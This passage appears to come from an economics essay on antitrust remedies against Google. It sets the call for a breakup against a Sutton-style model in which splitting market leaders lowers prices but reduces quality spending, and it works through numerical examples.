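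Some critics want to go much further than data sharing. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that judges did not break up Google after finding in two cases that it had violated the law. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser partly because lawful conduct, including the quality of its search engine, had helped it keep its monopoly.

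In Sutton's model, breaking up the leaders lowers prices but also reduces what each can spend on quality. Suppose a regulator splits the three firms in the market of 1,000 into six. The price falls by 20%. Each firm earns only 28 before sunk costs, but competition pushes it to spend 63, so some will leave. Even if the regulator could keep all six in business by capping their spending at what they earn, quality would be 26% lower and buyers would get about 7% less quality per dollar.

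The loss is larger when returns to quality spending diminish more slowly. With a γ of 2, which is within the range estimated for OpenRouter's developers, a very large market holds two firms. Splitting them into six would cut the price by 40% and quality by at least 53%, so buyers would get at least 21% less quality per dollar.
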